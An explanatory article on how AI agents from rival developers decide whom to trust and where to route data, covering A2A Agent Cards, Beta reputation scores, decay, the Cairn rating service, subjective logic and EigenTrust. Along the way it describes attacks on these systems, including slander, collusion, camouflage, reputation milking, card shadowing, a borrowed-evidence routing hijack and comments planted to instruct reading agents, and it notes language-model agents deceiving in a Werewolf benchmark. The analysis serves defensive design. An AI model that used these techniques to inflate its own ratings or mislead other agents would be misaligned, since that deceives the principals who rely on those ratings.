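# Trust and information routing among AI agents built by mutually distrusting developers

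## What is the problem when agents from rival developers exchange data?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that plans a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats the cycle. Agents from different companies have begun to exchange data and hand work to one another, often with no common owner who could vouch for either side. The study of trust and information routing among agents examines how an agent in that position decides which unfamiliar agents to ask and how far to rely on what they send back.

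Suppose a hospital asks a research agent from developer A to find out how often a certain backup battery fails within two years of purchase. Three data agents, one each from developers B, C and D, offer failure records. The research agent cannot inspect the models they run on, the instructions their developers gave them or the records behind their answers. It asks all three. The agents from B and C answer 2 per cent, and the agent from D answers 5 per cent. Every query costs money, so the research agent would rather ask only one of them next time, and it has to choose which.

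A *developer* is the organisation that builds an agent and can change its behaviour. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose interests the agent should serve, here the hospital. One party can be both, as when B runs an agent to sell B's own data. *Trust* is one agent's estimate of how reliable another will be at a given task, and it shows in how much the first agent accepts from the second without checking. Hu and Rong (2025) stress in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, a comparison of agent protocols, that trust has a direction and depends on context, so the research agent may sensibly trust D on batteries and ignore D on exchange rates. A *rating* is one agent's recorded judgement of another's conduct or output, and a *reputation* summarises many ratings of the same agent. *Routing* is choosing which agent to send data to or request data from.

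The developers in the example compete, but they also share some interests. Suppose C earns a commission whenever someone buys this battery. C wants the research agent to come back as a paying customer, so it has a reason to answer well, but the commission also gives it a reason to understate the failure rate. C and the hospital have *partly divergent interests*, meaning that they agree on some outcomes and conflict on others, so neither full honesty nor constant deceit serves C best. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the typical case as one where agents share an interest in the task succeeding but conflict over who gets the value from it. The study treats this mixture as the default where no shared agreement binds the parties.

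### Identity, competence and motive

The research agent needs to determine who C's agent is, whether it is any good at battery data, and whether it has a reason to mislead. These questions are easy to confuse because a bad answer looks much the same whether it comes from an impostor, an incompetent agent, or a dishonest one.

D's outlying figure of 5 per cent has several possible explanations. An impostor may have answered in D's name, or D's records may be poor. D may count every returned battery as a failure while B and C count only dead ones. Reid and colleagues call this sort of mismatch semantic divergence, and point out that it goes unnoticed because each side acts on its own reading. D may sell a competing battery and so have a reason to exaggerate. D's figure may also be correct.

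The match between B's and C's answers is also weak evidence that they are correct. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different organisations to use the same commercial models, and an outsider cannot tell whether they do unless an agreement requires disclosure. If the agents from B and C both filled gaps in their records with guesses from one model, the research agent has something closer to one independent answer than two.

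Hu and Rong define trust in an agent as the expectation that it has both the competence and the willingness to do the task. Competence and motive call for different evidence. The research agent can test C's competence with questions whose answers it already knows, but these tests reveal little about motive because C gains nothing by answering them falsely. C gains only from a false answer about the battery that earns it a commission, so it could answer ninety-nine questions well and still strategically misreport on the hundredth.

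### What A2A and MCP provide

Authentication verifies only who sent a message. The protocols that agents use to communicate verify little else.

D could offer its records through either of two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. D could run an MCP server that the research agent queries like a database. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers when it launched in December 2025. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects independent agents to each other. D could offer an A2A agent that takes on the question as a job. A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that it moved into the same foundation as MCP in August.

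Under A2A, D's agent publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The research agent fetches the card, picks a connection method from it and sends its question. D's agent normally opens a task with an ID, reports the task's state as it works, and returns the result. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a builder's guide on the foundation's site, attributes this design to the assumption that the other agent is opaque. The research agent sees a card, a task ID and a series of states, but not the tools, memory, model or plan behind them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists opaque execution among its guiding principles, so this limited view is deliberate, and rivals would hardly connect their agents otherwise. It also means that only D's agent has judged the work complete when a task reaches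 the state "completed".

Version 1.0 set exact rules for signing a card. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs it with a private key. The client gets the matching public key and checks the signature. If the client already knows D's key, this check prevents shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where work is sent. Signing is optional, however, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026), a vendor's blog post.

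A signature ties a card to a key, but someone reliable still has to tie the key to D. Even then, the research agent has learned only that the claim to know about batteries really comes from D. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) presents signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification", but Ghumare's account on the same site is more accurate. Ghumare writes that a signature secures the integrity of the card, and that the client must still decide whether it wants to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

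A2A has no standard registry for finding agents. A skill on an Agent Card consists of a name, some tags and some examples, with no fixed meaning, and Ghumare compares the examples to product copy. Hu and Rong, who examined the 2025 version, found that A2A left the vetting of agents to whoever deploys them and prescribed no ecosystem-wide reputation system. When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, it named reputation, agent identity and delegated authority as subjects for further standards. The foundation's summary of what version 1.0 added lists signed cards and several technical features, but not reputation. The research agent can learn from three Agent Cards that three agents offer battery data, but the cards give it no grounds for ranking them.

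It is hard to tell how much of this traffic already runs between rivals. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) claims production use in several industries, but the foundation hosted A2A at the time and had an interest in reporting large numbers. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that companies rarely connected agents to each other by design and kept their outward-facing agents tightly scoped. These accounts conflict less than they seem to. One of the deployments that the Agentic AI Foundation names is Huawei's phone assistant, which hands tasks to agents inside apps on Huawei's own platform. Those agents come from different developers, but they work under terms already set for the platform.

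### One owner, a shared agreement, or neither

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by exactly this, the minimum of common governance that binds any two agents in an exchange.

Under what they call singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If A owned all four agents in the example, the odd 5 per cent would be an engineering matter: A's staff could read the logs and the records of the agent that produced it. Agents still misunderstand each other in this setting, and errors still spread from one to the next, but no agent has a principal who profits from misleading the others. (Reid and colleagues allow that two departments of one company may have divergent interests, and they are willing to treat such departments as separate organisations.)

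Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment with binding rules, which the members may have written together or a marketplace operator may have set. B, C and D might then have agreed to a common definition of "failure", a shared identity system and a procedure for disputes. Reid and colleagues give an example where interests mostly coincide. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns while withholding customer data. Their example of diverging interests is Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Such an agreement doesn't let the research agent see any further into D's agent, since each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, but it does provide somebody who can vouch for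 D and hold D to a contract.

In an open environment, Reid and colleagues make distrust the starting point, with every interaction contained and verified. They are sceptical about judging strangers by their conduct, because evidence of conduct builds up only over many interactions and a hostile party can manipulate it. They therefore advise organisations to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. They also give some evidence that language-model agents are poor at spotting a deceiver. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest, agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players.

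This is good advice about what to let D's agent do, but it is less useful for deciding whom to ask. A research agent that needs a failure rate can't choose a source by treating B, C and D all alike as possible adversaries. Reid and colleagues suggest polycentric governance, in which agents voluntarily adopt common standards and rely on public infrastructure, such as identity registries and reputation systems, that no single authority runs. They judge that infrastructure to be largely immature.

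### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong distinguish six grounds on which one agent might rely on another. Applied to D's agent, they are:

- Brief: D's agent presents a signed credential in which an issuer, such as an auditor, attests to some property of it.
- Claim: D's agent describes itself, as on an Agent Card, and the research agent takes the description at face value.
- Proof: D's agent supplies cryptographic evidence that it carried out a certain computation or kept to a certain rule.
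- Stake: developer D puts down a deposit that it forfeits if its agent misbehaves.
- Reputation: agents that have dealt with D's agent before report how it went, and the research agent consults a summary of their reports.
- Constraint: technical limits on what D's agent can reach or do keep the damage small even if it behaves badly.

They think no single mechanism is enough. They would require proof and stake before any action that could do serious harm, and would let reputation influence which agents are chosen but never replace the safety checks.

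The stronger tools (proof, stake and constraint) are much less effective when agents exchange data. A proof can show that D's agent calculated 5 per cent correctly from its records, but not that the records are true. A deposit deters D from giving a false figure only if someone can establish that the figure was wrong, and Hu and Rong list reliable fault-finding among the things that stake requires. Constraint can keep D's agent away from the hospital's files, but it cannot stop the agent from sending a false number through the permitted channel. An agent whose principal bought D's data last year and has watched the batteries since has evidence of whether that data was accurate, which none of these mechanisms can provide.

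Reputation has a particular weakness because it depends on the honesty of many other agents, whose developers may be customers, suppliers or competitors of the rated agent's developer. A claim, by contrast, depends on the honesty of the agent that makes it, and a credential on the honesty of a named issuer. Hu and Rong list the assumptions behind reputation: participants give honest feedback, identities last long enough for a history to matter, and agents value their future dealings. C could have its agent give D's agent a bad rating. D could set up new agents to praise the old one, or abandon an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new one. Even if raters are honest, an agent can behave well until the stakes are high enough and then cheat, which Hu and Rong call reputation milking.

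Some builders are collecting ratings anyway. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a feedback registry, and Project NANDA at MIT is building a directory that scores each listed agent on accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Reid and colleagues object that NANDA's scores come from agents' reports about one another, so those agents can inflate or poison the scores, and no operator is accountable for the result. If the research agent asks E's agent about D's, it has to find out who E's agent is, whether that agent can judge battery data, and whether E gains from the answer.

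## How does an agent turn experience into ratings and choose where to send data?

Before the research agent asks anyone else about D, it can use its own experience. Suppose it has bought data from D's agent ten times, and the hospital's records later confirmed eight of the answers and contradicted two. Its estimate of D's reliability needs to account for the number of answers checked as well as the fraction confirmed, which is 0.8 here. The fraction alone would give a stranger a perfect score after one good answer.

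### From counts to an estimate

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for online marketplaces that rating systems for AI agents still use. It assumes that D has some unknown chance p of giving a good answer, and that before any dealings every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If D then succeeds r times and fails s times, the probability of that record for a given p is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Since the starting belief was flat, the agent's new belief about p has the same shape. Statisticians call this curve a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean is

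(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

For D this gives (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the agent's actual observations. A stranger therefore starts at 0.5, and one good answer raises its rating to 0.67 rather than 1.

The width of the curve matters as well as its mean. D's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.12. A partner with 80 successes and 20 failures would have a similar mean, 0.79, but a standard deviation of 0.04.

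Few exchanges are simply good or bad, so Jøsang and Ismail also let a rater count one as half a success and half a failure. They suggest giving more weight to valuable transactions, so that trivial ones can't dominate a rating. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other.

The harder step is deciding what to count. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of repeated negotiation among language-model agents, the model reads the public transcript and tallies positive and negative events under a rubric that excludes its own profit and any guesses about motives. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, which makes that part reproducible, though the tally still depends on the model's reading. The research agent may also have to wait two years for the hospital to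 learn how many batteries failed. Until then, the agent can record whether D agreed with B and C, but not whether D was right.

### When the estimate is good enough

Suppose the hospital gains 1 from a good exchange and loses 4 from a bad one. The expected result of asking D is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. In general, for a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L/(G + L). At D's current 0.75, the hospital would lose an average of 0.25 per exchange, so the research agent should not ask D. Three more successes in a row would raise p to exactly 0.8, and a fourth would raise it above the threshold.

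This threshold depends on the task and on the principal. A student who loses only 1 from a bad answer has a threshold of 0.5 and can use D's data. Checking answers can also lower the threshold. If the research agent could catch half of the bad answers before anyone relied on them, the average loss would fall to 2 and the threshold to 0.67, which D passes. A registry that labels D "trusted" or "untrusted" applies one threshold to users with very different losses.

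An agent can consider more than reputation when choosing where to send data. In *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent passing on a task also considers how well a candidate's abilities match the task and how well the candidate would fit into the chain of agents so far. A language model grades the chosen agent afterwards and adjusts its credit score.

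### Old evidence and thin evidence

The Beta model assumes that a partner's chance of success never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. This is risky with agents because a developer can replace the model an agent runs on. A partner with 98 successes and no failures has an estimate of 0.99. If its developer then switched to a model that always answered wrongly, the research agent would have 24 bad exchanges before the estimate dropped below 0.8.

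Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies its old counts before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, the total evidence levels off at the equivalent of ten exchanges, and the spoiled partner's rating falls below 0.8 after two failures. But forgetting also limits how high a rating can go. With the same factor, a flawless partner can reach only 0.92. With a factor of two-thirds or lower, no partner could get above 0.8, so the research agent would never route anything.

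Other systems discount evidence by age. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) describes FIRE, an early trust model for agents with different owners, in which a rating's weight falls exponentially with age. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a public rating service that halves the weight of its evidence every three days. If D went quiet for three days, its 8 successes and 2 failures would shrink to 4 and 1, and its estimate would fall from 0.75 to 0.71 and continue toward 0.5. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, instead shrinks both Beta parameters in proportion. D's estimate would stay at 0.75 however long it was silent, but with growing uncertainty. Under this second rule, if a router uses only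 the mean, a partner that earned 0.85 and then went silent stays above the threshold indefinitely.

When an agent has few observations, it should pull its estimate towards a default value, which is called *shrinkage*. The two imaginary exchanges in the Beta formula already do this mildly. Cairn shrinks the estimate further. It calculates a confidence c = n/(n + 3), where n is the amount of evidence left after decay, and reports a composite score of c times the Beta mean plus (1 − c) times 0.5. A single rating, even the worst possible, lowers a newcomer's Beta mean to 0.33 but its composite score only to 0.458, so one hostile rater can't do much damage.

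With ten fresh ratings, D would have a confidence of 0.77 and a composite of 0.69. The 0.8 threshold is a probability of success calculated from the hospital's gains and losses. A partner that never fails passes it after four exchanges if the router uses the Beta mean, but only after nine full-weight ratings if it uses Cairn's composite. A router that compares the composite with 0.8 is therefore stricter than the hospital's gains and losses require.

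A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous because it could belong to a stranger or to a partner with 50 successes and 50 failures. *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) avoids this with Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates missing evidence from negative evidence. Agents grade each of a partner's last ten responses from 0 to 1. The share of responses above an upper cut-off supports trust, the share below a lower cut-off supports distrust, and the rest stays uncommitted. All of a stranger's weight is uncommitted, so having no reputation differs from having a bad one. Cairn makes the same distinction by returning its confidence value with the score.

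### Trying partners with no record

A router that enforces the threshold strictly will never try a newcomer, because a newcomer starts at 0.5. It will also stop learning about D. Given D's record, there is still a 38 per cent chance that its true success rate is above 0.8, but the research agent can't find out without asking D again.

The expected loss from trying a newcomer depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose the research agent tests a newcomer until it either fails once or succeeds four times in a row, which would raise the agent's estimate to 0.83. From a flat starting belief, the newcomer has a one-in-five chance of passing, and the hospital loses about 1.9 on average from the test. Each later exchange with a newcomer that passed would gain about 0.17, so the hospital would need roughly 58 of them to justify the test, or somewhat fewer if the agent dropped the partner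 when it started to fail. If the hospital lost 1 instead of 4 from a bad answer, the first trial would have an average loss of zero. Agents should therefore try newcomers on questions where mistakes do little harm, although a partner with a motive to mislead may answer those particular questions honestly.

*Thompson sampling* is a standard way to spread such trials. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) describes the version that uses success and failure counts. The agent draws a random value from each partner's Beta distribution, asks the partner with the largest draw, and adds the result to that partner's counts. A newcomer's distribution is wide, so its draw is above 0.8 one time in five and is sometimes the largest. The distribution narrows as results come in, and a poor partner gradually stops being chosen. The procedure always picks a partner, so an agent that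 is allowed to choose no one should also compare the largest draw with its threshold.

Recent work applies the idea to AI systems. *Ballad* (2026) uses it to route requests among language models after trying each model a fixed number of times. *Position* (2026) argues that agent orchestration should follow Bayesian principles. It recommends carrying beliefs about each agent's competence from task to task, so that a router can weigh learning against cost.

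In FIRE, a consumer chooses between its most trusted provider and a random unrated one, and tries unrated providers less often as time passes. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations with 100 providers and 500 consumers, agents that relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well. Agents that could read references from a provider's earlier customers did better after five. The researchers assumed that every reference was honest, even though a provider in FIRE chooses which references to show.

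### One score per agent or one per skill

Suppose D's agent is right 90 per cent of the time about batteries and 40 per cent of the time about exchange rates, while B's is right 70 per cent of the time about both. If the research agent asks equally many questions of each kind, D's overall score is 65 per cent and B's is 70. A router that uses one score per agent would send every battery question to B and lose 20 percentage points of accuracy on those questions.

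The remedy is to keep a separate score for each skill, but this splits already scarce evidence among the scores. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) study when doing so is worthwhile. They used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. Fourteen agents had each attempted the same 168 tasks, and a program had checked the outcomes of all 2,352 attempts. They treated the main app in each task as the skill, which gave seven skills and 24 attempts per agent on each.

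Sending every task to the best overall agent gave an average score of 0.743 and completed 48.8 per cent of tasks. Sending each task to the best agent for its app raised the average score by 0.041, to 0.784, and the share of tasks completed to 54.2 per cent. Different agents did best on phone tasks, payments and music, a specialisation that the single overall score didn't show. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the average score rose by only 0.010.

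Even this modest gain is probably slightly overstated. The comparison uses the same attempts to pick each app's winner and to score it, so with honest data the gain can't be negative. With 24 attempts, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so some winners may have been lucky. Xia and Wang describe the effect as small, which they attribute to similar agents and a fairly large number of attempts per skill.

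They expect skill scores to help more where agents differ sharply and evidence is scarce. A router can then borrow evidence from related skills, which their estimator does by counting an attempt at a related skill as a fraction β of a direct attempt. In simulations with 12 agents, four skills and one attempt per agent and skill, borrowing reduced the average gap between the chosen agent and the best available one from 0.176 to 0.107. A β of just 0.1 gave almost all of this benefit. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing across assumed groups of skills made routing slightly worse.

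Attackers can also exploit borrowing. Xia and Wang added an agent with a perfect record on a note-taking app and no record on the phone app. Competence in the two apps was strongly correlated among the honest agents, so the router treated the note-taking record as evidence about phone tasks and sent them to the attacker. The gap between the chosen and the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94. One note-taking success was enough, because the estimator's weighted average consists entirely of borrowed evidence when an agent has no direct evidence. Reducing β doesn't help, since it cancels out of the average. Refusing to borrow for any agent with no direct attempts stopped this attack. An attacker could get around the rule by deliberately failing one phone task, but it then needed 64 note-taking successes before the router sent it phone tasks again.

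The one-success attack depends on an estimator without starting counts. If Xia and Wang had included the two imaginary exchanges of the Beta formula, one borrowed success at β = 0.1 would have raised the attacker's estimate from 0.5 to only 0.52. The attacker would have needed more than 30 such successes to pass 0.8. Starting counts make this attack harder, although successes at note-taking may still be easy to get.

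The research agent has a similar problem with C's motives. It could keep a separate count for questions on which C earns a commission, but evidence on those will be scarce. If it also relied on C's good record on other questions, C could build up that record when no commission was at stake and exploit it when one was. Xia and Wang's results don't cover this case directly, because they studied only outcomes that a program can verify.

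### Cairn, a shared rating service

Cairn is a working service that implements most of these methods. An agent looks up the score of a data source, tool or other agent before using it, and can submit a rating afterwards. Ratings run from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with written descriptions of each level. The rater attaches a weight to the rating, normally 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection without use. The rater can also add a description of the task, a written rationale, a list of what went wrong, measurements, and separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, latency and safety.

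Cairn stores each rating in a log that nobody can edit and adds it to the Beta counts. A rating of 0.7 at full weight adds 0.7 to the successes and 0.3 to the failures. Users can retrieve the ratings behind a score, or find a tool that suits their task by searching the rationales. To make rating easier, Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code. It passes each tool call and part of the result to a small language model, which drafts the rating.

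The evidence makes a rating easier to interpret, but the rater supplies all of it, including the weight. Chard and colleagues describe no check that the interaction took place. An agent that never used D's service could write a plausible rationale for a bad rating.

They tested the scoring method in a simulation in which agents repeatedly chose a peer, used it and rated it. Some peers always gave wrong answers, some made occasional mistakes and some lied in their ratings. The results are averages over 100 runs. For agents that made occasional mistakes, the final score differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. The attacks went as follows:

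- Slander: dishonest agents rated everyone 0. They caused almost no false accusations while they were a minority, but as they approached half of the population, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents.
- Collusion: members of a group answered one another correctly, gave one another top ratings and rated outsiders 0. The system detected them while they were a minority, and detection collapsed beyond that point.
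- Camouflage: agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. The system caught 95 per cent of them within the simulated period and the rest when the researchers extended it.

Honest raters in this simulation learned immediately whether an answer was right, which the research agent often can't do. The results on slander and collusion also depend on who makes up the majority of raters, and one party may be able to register many raters.

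The most useful result for routing is that a strict trust filter can keep agents from identifying bad peers. Chard and colleagues compared how well three ways of choosing a peer detected agents that always answered wrongly. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of flagged agents that were actually bad, and has a maximum of 1. Random choice scored 1.00, and choice in proportion to trust scored 0.94. A strict filter, which used only peers with a composite of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, scored 0.07 because it stopped sending requests to doubtful agents, so no one gathered the evidence needed to identify the bad ones. The low F1 doesn't mean that users of the filter got bad answers, since they were avoiding those agents. But the filter also excludes good newcomers, because they start with a confidence of 0.

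Decay causes some exploration. Once flagged, a camouflaged agent gets few requests, but its bad record then fades and someone tries it again. Each time this happens, the requester gets a bad answer before the system flags the agent again. Rapid decay also requires a steady supply of ratings. By Cairn's formula, a tool that receives one perfect rating a week never gets above a confidence of 0.29, and Cairn recommends nothing below 0.3.

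Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources. The right tool or source appeared among the first five results 65 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of the time if its ratings were mostly negative, because reports of failure resemble a description of the task less than reports of success do. A dangerous tool may therefore be missing from the results even when Cairn holds warnings about it.

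The production case used Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters, for 14,966 ratings in total. About 73 per cent of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10 per cent below 0.35. The low-scoring agents mostly posted lazy or self-promoting comments, although the model also flagged 18 attempts to slip instructions to agents reading the comments. The agents' averages had almost no correlation with karma, Moltbook's own popularity score (r = 0.02). A second model, Claude Sonnet, rated 3,306 of the comments, and its ratings largely matched the first model's (r = 0.85).

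The case shows that two language models agree on which comments look careful, and that popularity doesn't track their judgement. This is narrower than Chard and colleagues' conclusion that the ratings separate trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones. Nobody checked whether the high-scoring agents were more truthful or did better work for anyone who relied on them, and the raters were not rival agents with something to gain. Three half-weight ratings can move the composite score by only 0.07, which is a suitably small amount.

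### What a rating attaches to

All of these calculations assume that an agent does not change after the research agent rates it. Jøsang and Ismail assume that a login system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity, but D can keep its name and replace the model, prompt or database behind it. Xia and Wang's results suggest that such a change could make old ratings unreliable. Each of their 14 agents combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the software that organises its planning and tool use. The best phone agent used one scaffold with GPT-4 Turbo, and the best payments agent used another with GPT-4o. If a developer swapped either part, the agent's skills could change while its old scores stayed the same.

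Cairn attaches ratings to an identifier that the rater supplies, after removing superficial differences in spelling or web parameters. This groups ratings of the same service, but it also combines ratings of D's agent from before and after an update into one score. Only the decay of older ratings then protects against outdated ones, and setting the half-life means guessing how often agents change.

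A registry could instead rate each version separately, but every update would then return D to 0.5. That would punish developers for fixing bugs and let a developer with a bad record erase it by releasing an update. Carrying over part of the old record is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the previous version had 98 successes and no failures, and the research agent counts each success as a tenth of one. The new version starts at 0.92, but two failures would take it below 0.8. It still borrows a reputation that it hasn't earned, which is what Xia and Wang's attacker exploited.

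Version ratings also require the research agent to know when a version has changed. A2A hides an agent's model and tools by design, so in practice D would have to announce the update. An honest developer might do so, but one that has changed its prompt to favour its own batteries has an incentive to hide the change. Otherwise, the research agent would notice only when results got worse, which could take two years for battery failures.

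Rating the developer avoids this problem, because D remains responsible whichever model it uses. FIRE already allowed something similar with rules based on relationships, such as trusting any agent that belongs to a particular owner. A developer's record also builds up faster than any single version's. But it combines D's battery agent with everything else D runs, so it has the same fault as the single global score. The research agent can use D's overall record as a weak starting point for a new version and let direct results on battery questions outweigh it. Yu and Singh simulated an agent that earned a high reputation and then answered only a quarter of the queries it could have answered. Its reputation collapsed, but in a community of 100 agents it eventually drifted back to zero, the same as a newcomer's. In a community of 20, a similar agent's reputation stayed negative. Yu and Singh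 suggested that agents keep blacklists to tell agents with a bad history from newcomers.

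## How can an agent use the ratings of agents it has never met?

Suppose a new supplier, F, offers battery records. The research agent has never dealt with F, but E's agent reports that F gave it 16 good answers and 2 bad ones. The research agent could use those 18 experiences, but it has only E's word for them. *Trust propagation* means estimating trust in a stranger from the ratings of agents one already trusts. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* (Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, 2006) illustrates the simplest form, transitivity, with an example in which Alice trusts Claire because Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Claire.

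### Discounting a witness's report

The research agent should believe E's report only as far as it trusts E as a witness. Subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, turns this into arithmetic. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. A record of r successes and s failures gives

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

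To get a single estimate, the agent adds part of its uncertainty u to its belief b. If it adds half, the estimate b + u/2 equals the Beta mean from the previous section. E's opinion of F, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), then gives an estimate of 0.8 + 0.1/2 = 0.85.

The research agent also needs an opinion of E as a judge of suppliers. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) calls this *referral trust*, as opposed to *functional trust*, which concerns how well an agent does the job itself. Suppose E has recommended eight suppliers before, and seven turned out well. The research agent's referral trust in E is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the discounting rule gives it this opinion of F:

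- belief: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- disbelief: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- uncertainty: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

The estimate for F drops from 0.85 to 0.745, which is below the hospital's threshold of 0.8. Converted back into counts, E's 18 experiences are equivalent to about 3 successes and 0.4 failures. E would need a record of 13 good recommendations and no bad ones before this report could raise the estimate above the threshold.

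The research agent's disbelief in E adds to its uncertainty about F, so it ignores a known liar instead of believing the opposite of what the liar reports. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) considers a simpler rule that passes on a witness's certain disbelief at full strength, however little anyone trusts the witness. Under that rule, a single discredited competitor could ruin F's reputation.

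A second witness helps if it is independent. If G's agent matches E's in its experience with F and its record as a witness, the research agent can add the two discounted sets of counts, which raises the estimate to 0.801. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, lists several ways to combine opinions, and which one to use depends on whether the sources are independent or correlated. If G only repeats what it heard from E, the research agent should count the report once.

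The same care applies when two independent reports both arrive through E. If the research agent merges them and then discounts the result by its trust in E, it gets 0.758. If it discounts each report separately and then merges them, it gets 0.801 and wrongly accepts F, because it has counted E's honesty as evidence twice. The agent therefore needs to know the route each report took, which a bare score doesn't include.

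### Long chains

E may never have dealt with F and may be passing on what another agent told it. If every witness in the chain has the same record as E, each additional witness multiplies the remaining belief by 0.7. The estimate for F is 0.745 with one witness, 0.67 with two, 0.62 with three and 0.56 with five. The estimate for a complete stranger is 0.5, so a chain of five witnesses is nearly useless.

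*Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (2019) uses a rule that keeps the total amount of evidence constant along a chain of witnesses but turns part of it into uncertain evidence at each step, so uncertainty grows with every link. *Trust transitivity in social networks* reports that in a large random network, the average trust between two members vanishes unless a certain fraction of links carry absolute trust, meaning trust with no doubt. Agents from rival developers have little reason to trust one another absolutely, so chains of one or two witnesses are probably the useful limit for them.

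### EigenTrust step by step

In a network of thousands of agents, many chains of different lengths connect any two of them, and tracing each one is impractical. In 2003 Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a way to add up all the chains at once. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some members (peers) uploaded fake files. It works as follows:

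1. Each agent i subtracts its bad exchanges with agent j from its good ones.
2. It sets negative results to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j, and i's shares add up to 1.
3. To judge a stranger k, it asks each agent j for cⱼₖ and weights the answer by cᵢⱼ.
4. It repeats this with the acquaintances of its acquaintances, and so on.

After enough rounds, every agent normally arrives at the same list of scores. Kamvar and colleagues describe these scores using a random walk, in which a visitor moves from agent to agent, choosing the next one with a probability equal to the current agent's trust in it. An agent's score is the share of time the visitor spends at that agent.

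Dividing by the sum in step 2 prevents an agent from handing out unlimited trust, but it loses information. A partner with a terrible record gets zero trust, the same as a stranger. An agent with two excellent partners gives each half of its trust, as does an agent with two mediocre ones.

Colluding agents can also trap the visitor by trusting only one another. Kamvar and colleagues therefore send it back, with probability a at each step, to a small set of *pre-trusted* agents. The scores then satisfy

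t = (1 − a)C′t + ap.

The list of scores is t, and C is the table of trust shares, with one row for each rater. C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped (its transpose), so that trust passes from rater to rated. The list p divides a total of 1 among the pre-trusted agents and gives everyone else zero. The calculation starts with t = p and repeatedly replaces t with the right-hand side until t stops changing. An agent that trusts nobody gets p as its row in C.

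### Four agents, two of them colluding

In an example with four agents, a = 0.2 and p puts all its weight on agent 1. Agent 1 gives 0.8 of its trust to agent 2 and 0.2 to agent 3. Agent 2 gives all of its trust to agent 1. Agents 3 and 4 collude, and each gives all of its trust to the other.

The scores start at (1, 0, 0, 0). After one round they are (0.20, 0.64, 0.16, 0), and after two they are (0.71, 0.13, 0.03, 0.13). The changes then get smaller until the scores settle at about 0.41, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.15. The colluding pair ends up with a third of all trust, although its only outside support is the 0.2 that agent 1 gives to agent 3.

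That support adds about 0.066 to the pair's combined score in each round. The pair keeps 80 per cent of its existing score and loses 20 per cent through the jumps back to agent 1, so its score builds up to five times the amount added each round. Collusion benefits both agent 3 and its partner. If agent 3 gave its trust to agent 1 instead, its score would be 0.09, half of what it gets by colluding.

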